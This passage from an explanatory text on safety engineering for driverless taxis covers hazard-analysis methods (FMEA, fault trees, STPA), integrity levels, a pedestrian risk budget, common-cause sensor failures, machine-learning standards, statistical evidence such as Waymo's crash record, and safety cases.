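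The formula helps the engineers decide where to spend money. A better camera may do little to prevent the event as long as a failure of either the computer or the brakes can cause it on its own.

A fault tree includes only the causes its analyst thought of, and calculating an overall probability from it requires a probability for each cause. Leveson and Thomas object that this treats every cause as a random event. A brake hose may burst at random, but a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same inputs arrive. How often those inputs arrive depends on the streets where the vehicle drives and can't be estimated from the program text.

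### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas use as an example, would have been hard to foresee with either method because no part broke. The touchdown sensors in the spacecraft's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

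System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, looks for accidents of this kind as well as for broken parts. It treats safety as a matter of control. After listing losses and hazards, the analyst draws the control structure. In a single taxi, the driving computer commands the brakes, the sensors report back to the computer, and a remote operator can instruct it. The analyst then takes each command and asks in which circumstances it would be unsafe:

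| How the command is unsafe | Example for the taxi's brake command |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the taxi's path and the computer does not command braking |
| Given when it should not be | The computer brakes hard for a shadow while a cyclist rides close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer commands braking when the taxi can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes after the first of two children has crossed |

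Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could happen. Suppose that, to avoid braking for litter, the taxi's software confirms a pedestrian only after it has seen an object continuously for half a second. A woman walks behind a parked van. When she reappears, the software treats her as a new object and restarts the half-second wait, so the taxi brakes too late. An FMEA would probably leave this out because every part did what its specification required. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find it because the method involves asking why a brake command might come late.

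Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe command provably complete. The four kinds cover the ways a command can go wrong, but an analyst still has to think of situations such as the one with the van. STPA is a worst-case method by design. It gives no credit for existing safeguards and calculates no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the taxi meets a limit of 10⁻⁷.

### How much each method finds

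According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, and it cost much less. Other comparisons have had more mixed results.

Sulaman and colleagues found 22 hazards in the collision-avoidance system with STPA and 21 with FMEA. Eleven of the STPA hazards match 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. (A diagram in the paper gives nine instead of 11, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22.) The two methods did about equally well on software. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost or delayed messages between parts. Neither method found any hazards from human error, perhaps because the driver has so little to do in this system. The study compared only one analysis by each method, both of the same system,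 and other analysts might have missed different hazards. Even so, the eight hazards that STPA missed show that it does not always find everything FMEA finds.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
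|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all software safety requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements and took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it costs less, at least for beginners. It still found slightly more per hour of work than FMEA, at 23 per cent of the requirements against 21. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more with longer ones. The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so they measure how long each group's list was, not how far the lists overlapped or how many requirements all three groups missed.

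Safety engineers want that last number most. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with the hazards that people report over the system's lifetime. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google that came close to this. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, and the cause of an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened.

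STPA can also produce more scenarios than people can review. The German paper *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) reports 103 different scenarios for one hazard of an automated vehicle. At that rate, the taxi company's ten hazards would produce about a thousand. The paper does not settle how to check that such an analysis is thorough, or how to carry one out for a whole vehicle.

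Using more than one method makes sense when the evidence is this thin. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) considers four methods for automatic emergency brakes and discusses combining them. The taxi company could use FMEA for the hardware, STPA for the interactions between software, operators and traffic, and a fault tree to turn the results into a probability.

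### Integrity levels

A company cannot put equal effort into every function, so engineers give each safety function an integrity level, a grade of required rigour based on the risk it controls. Brakes, for example, need more rigour than cabin lights. Higher levels set lower permitted failure rates for hardware and stricter rules for design, review and testing. These rules matter most for software, which does not wear out and so has no failure rate to look up.

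IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A wall chart by PR electronics, which makes industrial instruments, gives the failure bands, citing the related standard for the process industry:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
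|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To assign a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they can accept. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow and kill someone once every 10 years if nothing stopped it, and the acceptable frequency is once every 5,000 years. The cut-off valve must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most 1 occasion in 500, a probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which falls within SIL 2.

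The valve's chance of failing when needed also depends on how often it is tested. If it sticks once in 100 years on average and nobody notices until the next test, yearly tests leave it stuck for about half a year each time. Its chance of failing when needed is then 0.01 × ½, or 5 × 10⁻³, which is still in the SIL 2 band but above the limit for this tank. With a test every four years, the chance rises to 2 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1.

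ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that the people involved could hardly avoid the harm. The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the scores produces the same answer: a total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

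If a driverless taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian, the fault scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure because the taxi drives among pedestrians all day, and 3 for controllability because nobody on board can brake. The total of 10 makes it ASIL D. In an ordinary car, the same fault might score 2 for controllability because an attentive driver could step on the pedal, which would make it ASIL C. For random hardware failures, the standard's target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. It sets no numerical target for ASIL A.

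Civil aviation grades failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The usual probability limits per flight hour are 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. Software that could contribute to a failure condition must be developed to a matching level of rigour, with A the strictest. The FAA's guidance in *AC 25.1309-1B* includes a method for calculating the average probability per flight hour.

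According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of the total. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, the limit for each would need to be three times stricter.

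A design that meets a numerical target on paper may not meet it in flight. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries that expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### A budget for pedestrian conflicts

The taxi company can divide its limit in the same way as the aircraft industry. Suppose it allows 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for conflicts with pedestrians and keeps the other 6 × 10⁻⁸ for everything else, such as cyclists, junctions and fires. A conflict here means that a pedestrian will be hit unless the taxi responds. If a taxi meets 0.1 conflicts an hour, and a pedestrian dies in 5 per cent of those in which it fails to respond, the permitted chance of a miss, m, follows from:

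0.1 × m × 0.05 = 4 × 10⁻⁸

m = 8 × 10⁻⁶

The taxi may miss at most 8 pedestrians per million conflicts. A fleet of 1,000 taxis operating 3.65 million hours a year would meet about 365,000 conflicts a year. At that limit, it would miss about three pedestrians a year and kill one roughly every seven years.

The equation gives the company three ways to reduce deaths. Better sensors lower m. A route that avoids school gates at closing time lowers the number of conflicts. A lower speed makes a collision less likely to kill. If it halved the 5 per cent, the taxi could miss twice as many people within the same budget. The taxi would also have more time to stop, so m would probably fall. A team responsible only for the camera may overlook the last two options, which is a good reason to write the budget for the whole taxi first.

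The budget also shows that hardware faults are a small part of the problem. Eight misses per million conflicts comes to 8 × 10⁻⁷ misses an hour, which is 80 times the ASIL D target for hardware. If each hardware fault caused one miss, a taxi that just met the target would use little more than 1 per cent of its budget. The rest covers misses of pedestrians that occur while all the hardware is working.

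### When both sensors miss for the same reason

Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the taxi brakes if either of them detects somebody. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

That is one miss per million conflicts, well inside the budget of eight. But the calculation assumes that a pedestrian the camera misses is no harder than anyone else for the radar to find. A single problem can weaken both sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Examples include heavy rain, a fault in a shared power supply, and a programmer's mistake in the software that combines the sensors' signals.

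A simple model assigns a fraction β of each sensor's misses to causes that defeat both, and treats the rest as independent. With β at 5 per cent:

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

The taxi now misses 51 pedestrians per million conflicts, more than six times its budget. Pedestrian conflicts alone would cause about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, two and a half times the limit for the whole taxi.

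Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so a third sensor that fails for the same shared reasons would reduce the misses only from 51 to 50. To stay within the budget with two sensors, the company has to reduce β to about 0.7 per cent or make each sensor more than six times better. Different kinds of sensor, separate power supplies and separate software teams help to lower β. β is hard to measure because the engineers need to observe enough shared misses to estimate it, and shared misses are rare.

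If the taxi brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it will also brake for every false alarm from either one, and sudden braking for no reason is one of the unsafe commands in the STPA table. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most false alarms but raise the miss rate to about 2 in 1,000, roughly 250 times the budget.

The aircraft batteries had a different kind of shared cause. If a battery malfunctioned, a ventilation system was supposed to open valves to clear the smoke, but the same malfunction shut down the system's power supply, so the valves stayed shut. In a fault tree, an analyst should draw such a cause as its own basic event, so that it appears as a minimal cut set with a single member. An analyst who overlooks it will multiply two small probabilities as if the failures were independent, and the result will be too low.

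### Writing the requirements

Engineers can write many requirements by stating the opposite of an unwanted behaviour. If releasing the brakes while a second child is crossing is unsafe, the computer must keep the brakes on until the path is clear. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution too early. Requiring the taxi to detect pedestrians in the dark, rather than to have a thermal camera, lets engineers also consider better headlights or a ban on night service. Leveson and Thomas also link each requirement to the unsafe command and the hazard behind it, so that an engineer who later wants to delete the requirement can see its purpose.

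The analyses above might give the taxi company requirements like these:

| Where it comes from | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | If snow starts during a journey, the taxi must stop in a safe place |
| FMEA | The taxi must detect a dirty lens before it picks up a passenger |
| Fault tree | No single power fault may disable both sensors |
| STPA | A pedestrian who reappears from behind an obstacle must not restart the confirmation delay |
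| Budget | The taxi must miss no more than 8 pedestrians per million conflicts |

The budget of eight misses covers the sensors, the computer and the brakes together. If the computer and the brakes account for two, the sensors are allowed six. Every supplier would like a larger share, so someone with authority over the whole vehicle has to divide the budget.

### What learned components change

The taxi almost certainly recognises pedestrians with a neural network, which engineers train on labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand. This complicates every step described so far, starting with the requirements.

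Engineers have to define a pedestrian before they can test whether the network finds pedestrians. The definition should presumably include a child on a scooter, a man in a wheelchair and somebody lying in the road. It should exclude a shop-window dummy, except when people are carrying it across the street. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they have specified. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes the related point that an automatic check can apply a formal definition perfectly while the definition leaves out part of what people wanted.

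A learned component can also do harm without malfunctioning. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the US accident investigators, who found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". They also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. An FMEA of that car could have listed every way the camera might break and still missed this hazard. Dobbe draws two possible requirements from the accident, either that the system can detect a crossing lorry or that it is used only where missing one cannot cause a crash.

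The circumstances that expose such a weakness, which ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions, may be rare. Some are easy to imagine, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. Others are combinations, such as wet asphalt, a reflective jacket and a recent change of lane, and Burton and McDermid think that many of these are difficult if not impossible to predict. Even rare conditions matter because the taxi's budget is so small. Eight conditions, each present in one conflict in a million and certain to cause a miss, would use all of it. The German STPA paper shows how far analysis can go at an early stage of design. Of its 103 scenarios, 55 concerned weaknesses that needed no fault, and the paper connected those to 18 triggering conditions, but it could not show that the list was complete.

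Redundancy helps less than expected, because two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found strongly correlated errors, even between large and accurate models from different companies. A camera network and a radar network have less in common than two language models do, but the finding still gives the taxi company a reason to measure how often its networks fail together before assuming a β of 0.7 per cent.

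### Standards for machine learning

Several standards bodies have tried to fill the gaps that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 leave. Their documents differ in subject and authority. A company can claim to conform to a full standard, but a technical report only provides information.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that behave dangerously without a fault | Full standard, published in 2022 |
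| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions in any industry | Technical report, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Committee draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft |

Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions, then either improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive, and repeat. Finally, they must argue that the remaining unknown conditions are rare enough. Burton and McDermid object that the standard covers only technical weaknesses and does nothing to help a vehicle handle unforeseen conditions. They want engineers to design for these conditions as well, so that a taxi slows down or stops when it cannot interpret a situation.

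ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI component. It covers safety requirements for the component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that it is safe enough. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when an industry needs guidance before a full standard can be ready, and must convert or withdraw it within six years. Carmakers can use the document now, but it is likely to change.

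ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. The usage level describes how much depends on the AI, from A1, where it makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no influence on the safety function. The technology class runs from I, for AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards, to III, for AI where existing techniques do not work.

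Flehmig and colleagues designed their system for level D. It forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread inside a ship during refuelling, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts off the hydrogen when enough has built up in the air to burn, even if the forecast is wrong.

The taxi company can't copy this arrangement completely, because finding pedestrians is the safety function and no conventional program does it well from camera images. It can still use the three designs in the report. The first puts a non-AI backup beside the network, such as a simple radar rule that brakes for any large object close ahead. This rule will sometimes stop the taxi for a bush, but it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a pedestrian. The second limits what the network may do, such as how fast it may drive past parked cars. The third has several networks vote, which helps only to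 the extent that their errors are independent.

According to Flehmig and colleagues, TR 5469 gives no recommendations for some problems, and no full standard yet covers AI in safety-related systems generally. ISO/IEC TS 22440 should go further, but it is a committee draft and can still change substantially.

Aviation has the strictest limits on failure rates but does not yet have a finished standard for machine learning. Working groups from the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, which Tan describes as still a draft. It will define how to develop a machine-learning component, from its requirements and data onwards. Until it is finished, companies can use a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper adds steps for managing data and model training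 to the usual sequence of design and testing. Because it is guidance, a manufacturer that follows it still has to agree with the agency on what evidence will be enough for each project.

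## Showing that the technical system meets its target

The taxi company now has a design and a list of requirements, but it still has to show that the finished taxis stay below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Because this limit is so low, running the taxis and counting the deaths would take years to give a meaningful result.

### How many hours without a death

Suppose a fleet causes fatal accidents at a constant average rate of r per hour, each independent of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−rT). A long run without deaths is good evidence only if a fleet at the limit would be unlikely to manage it by luck. Statisticians usually want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, and call the result 95 per cent confidence:

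e^(−rT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For a limit of 10⁻⁷, T is 30 million hours. Fifty prototypes would need 164 years to drive that long, a fleet of 1,000 taxis a little over eight years, and a fleet of 100,000 about a month.

Even a safe fleet can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death. After one death, the company needs about 47 million hours in total to reach the same confidence, which would take 1,000 taxis 13 years.

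The company therefore cannot get the direct evidence until it has released the taxis in large numbers, so people in the city bear the risk while the company is still measuring it. If the taxis are exactly at the limit, they will kill three people on average in 30 million hours of driving.

The formula also assumes that the taxis stay the same. Tan sets the same condition for the equivalent rule for counted trials, which is that n independent trials without a failure support a chance of failure below about 3/n. If the company updates its software every month, each version in the small fleet runs for only about 300,000 hours. That supports a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target. The company can add the months together only if it assumes that no update made the taxis worse.

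Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12 and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

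Aircraft software has a stricter target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The two NASA researchers also examine two possible shortcuts:

- Engineers can extrapolate from the errors they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent per input as programmers removed errors. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.
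- Engineers can test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, but a flight computer handles at least ten a second.

Littlewood also concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims. He and Lorenzo Strigini give a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993): if all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing.

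Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks they should do so where they can, because a company that merely follows a standard may miss risk reductions that ALARP would require. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which does not rule out quantification for slow systems and modest targets. The taxi limit is at the edge of the range they consider infeasible. But they assumed that a developer could rarely afford to test more than ten copies, and a taxi company can have thousands on the road.

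### Evidence that arrives sooner

Before release, the company must use substitutes for the death count. Each provides a result sooner but depends on an assumption the company may be unable to check.

The company can count something more common than deaths, such as injuries, collisions or missed pedestrians. To support the budget of eight misses per million pedestrian conflicts, it needs about 375,000 conflicts without a miss. The small fleet would encounter that many conflicts in about a year. The company must then assume that it knows what share of misses are fatal and that this share stays constant. A software change that prevented only gentle collisions, for example, would lower the collision count but not the number of deaths.

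With 10,000 computers running simulations in real time, the company could simulate 30 million hours in about four months. But the simulations have to reproduce how real pedestrians behave and how real sensors fail. If nobody has programmed a woman who disappears behind a van, the simulator will not expose the fault that restarts the half-second wait. The European Commission makes the credibility of a manufacturer's simulation tools a separate part of the approval process.

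Scenario tests put the vehicle in chosen situations, often on a track. The Commission requires an automated vehicle travelling in a town at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle need only reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers must add scenarios for other foreseeable critical situations. Passing shows that the taxi can handle the tested situations, but the company has to assume that these resemble the dangers on its streets.

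Scenario tests are much better at exposing a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also found dangerous situations not previously identified for this system. A tester can find a crash rate that high in a few days of driving.

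The company can also use what it knew before the test, such as its design analysis or the record of an earlier model. Bayes' theorem gives this prior evidence a numerical weight. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that the taxi's rate is 10⁻⁸, and allow a 10 per cent chance that a serious mistake has made it 10⁻⁶. One year without a death in the small fleet reduces the chance of the serious mistake to 0.3 per cent, so the company can apparently show that it meets the target seven years early. This result depends on the engineers having ruled out every rate in between. If they are only 80 per cent sure of the good rate, and add a 10 per cent chance that the rate is twice the limit to the 10 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the same year reduces the chance that the rate is twice the limit only to about 6 per cent.

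Finally, the company can start with a few taxis and add more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, planned to begin driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa with its own employees as passengers. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from a list of interested riders before opening the service to everyone in August 2026.

Staged release does more to limit harm than to prove safety. If the taxis are ten times worse than the limit, 1,000 of them will kill somebody about every 100 days, while 100,000 will kill about one person a day. Starting small lets the company discover the problem after fewer deaths. But a year without a death in a fleet of 100 taxis rules out only death rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶, some 80 times the limit. With each expansion, the company also assumes that the new streets are like the old ones.

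### The record of one driverless fleet

Waymo reports that, by the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This baseline comes from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's vehicles drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also adjusts the baseline for the 32 per cent that the US road-safety regulator estimates are not reported to the police.

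| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human baseline as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the baseline.

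Even the bottom of the first interval is a large improvement on human driving, but it does not show that the fleet meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the distance is too short. Unless the vehicles averaged less than about 9 mph, they drove for fewer than 30 million hours.

The table can also be used to check how well more common events predict rarer ones. In the human baseline, about 1 injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes therefore overstated the danger here, but in other cases it could understate it.

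One reason is that driverless vehicles have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort operators' crash reports by type and compared them with a national sample of police reports on human drivers. Crashes involving a single vehicle, or a vehicle turning across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, less than half in most comparisons. The model agreed with the official coding only 74 per cent of the time. Correcting for its errors strengthens the result for single-vehicle crashes, but Jang could not measure the model's accuracy on turning crashes.

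Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports one, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Waymo adds unreported human crashes to the baseline, which assumes that those crashes resemble the minor incidents that driverless operators have to report. Teoh and colleagues instead read each driverless report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was yes or possibly for 22 per cent of the incidents.

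IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for this reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their average rate, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence.

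Several objections apply to one or both comparisons:

- The human baseline includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo replies that nobody has the mileage data for a baseline of sober, attentive ones. An insurance study does deal with the related objection that older cars make the human record worse. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers of the latest vehicles.
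- An empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes in the sample and 66 per cent of the human ones, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that gap to empty vehicles. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but this part of the benefit is not evidence of better driving.
- Operators write the crash reports. In 26 crashes where the damage indicated that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, Jang's language model, working from the operator's account, agreed in only seven.
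- The results apply only where the taxis drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the vehicles use only urban roads that have already been mapped.
- Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few to analyse. The result describes the fleet's history and may not describe the latest release.

None of these is likely to account for a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes, but together they make its exact size uncertain and limit the result to the streets and years in the data. The comparison also covers only one company. IIHS points out that other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

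### A safety case for the pedestrian hazard

No single test shows that the system meets its target, so the company has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain why together they are enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes a fact, and may be a test result, for example. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

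For the pedestrian hazard, the taxi company might make this claim: within its operational design domain, version 12 of the taxi's software causes no more than 4 × 10⁻⁸ pedestrian deaths per hour. Its argument follows the pedestrian budget: upper limits on conflicts, on misses and on the share of misses that kill together give an upper limit on deaths. Each limit needs its own claim and evidence, and a good case also records the doubts:

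| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi meets at most 0.1 conflicts an hour | One million hours of driving with a human supervisor on board | Most of the driving took place by day, when fewer people leave bars |
| It misses at most 8 pedestrians per million conflicts | No misses in 400,000 recorded conflicts | The recordings include only people whom some sensor noticed |
| At most 5 per cent of misses are fatal | Police records of pedestrians hit at up to 50 km/h | Human drivers usually brake before impact, and a taxi that misses somebody does not |
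| Version 12 is no worse than version 11, which made the recordings | Both versions processed the same recordings | A recording cannot show how people would have reacted to the new version's driving |

Writing the case down makes its weak points visible. The third doubt suggests that the 5 per cent figure is too low, so the company could look for records of drivers who did not brake. Even if the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the first three claims, its confidence that all three are true may be as low as 85 per cent.

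### Doubt about the specification, the system and the argument

Burton and McDermid distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in such a case. Specification uncertainty concerns whether the company has defined safe behaviour, the acceptable risk and the driving conditions completely and correctly. Technical uncertainty concerns how the system will perform, for example when it encounters something new. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the argument and its evidence justify the claim and will continue to justify it.

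The distinction is useful because more testing does not resolve all three. Suppose the company's definition of a pedestrian leaves out children on scooters. The people who label the recordings use the same definition, so the test does not count a miss when a taxi ignores such a child. Testing another million conflicts would not reveal the error, because it is in the specification. Suppose instead that the definition is right but the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in a reflective raincoat under street lights. This is technical uncertainty, and more varied tests could expose the problem. Finally, suppose the definition and the network are both good, but all the evidence comes from one dry summer. The taxis may also be safe in the rain, but the company has not shown that they are.

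Burton and McDermid also separate uncertainty that engineers can express as a probability from uncertainty that they can only describe as possible scenarios. The most severe form is complete ignorance of something relevant. The system cannot warn anyone about a danger missing from its model of the world, so the warning has to come from outside. The 95 per cent in a safety case covers only the uncertainty that engineers can express as a probability, but readers can easily mistake it for confidence in the whole case.

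### How a reviewer judges the case

A reviewer, preferably one who does not depend on the company, first checks the main claim. It should name the software version, the operating conditions and the limit, because a claim that "the taxi is safe" cannot be tested. The reviewer then asks whether the supporting claims, if all true, would prove the main claim. In the example they would not. The company counts pedestrians the taxi fails to detect, but the table leaves out late braking, which can also kill.

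The reviewer then examines the evidence, including how the company collected it and what the company left out. The European Commission's rules require authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety concept and audit its safety management system, which is its set of procedures for controlling risk. The authorities can also run their own tests to check any of the technical requirements. Tests that the manufacturer did not choose are especially valuable because it could not prepare for them.

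Reviewers find it hard to spot hazards missing from a safety case, since the document can be clear and consistent about everything it includes. Comparing it with accident records and a separate hazard analysis helps. Outdated evidence is easier to find if every result carries a version number. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, whereas the supplier of an AI component may change it without telling the company that uses it. A sound safety case may then be out of date within two months.

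Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a taxi is safe will naturally collect successful tests. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A company can do some of this within a safety case by having a separate team try to refute each claim and by recording failed tests alongside successful ones.

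A poorly prepared safety case can leave fatal hazards in place. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case largely as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

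### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Leveson complained in 2011 that their supporters had hardly tested this. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without safety cases, but regulators usually require them across a whole industry at once, often after a disaster and together with other reforms. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. It also gave the industry a new safety regulator, HSE, so if accidents later fell, researchers could not tell which change had helped.

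The Nimrod case is evidence that a poor safety case can give false reassurance. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and focusing them on the main hazards. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the system is safe.

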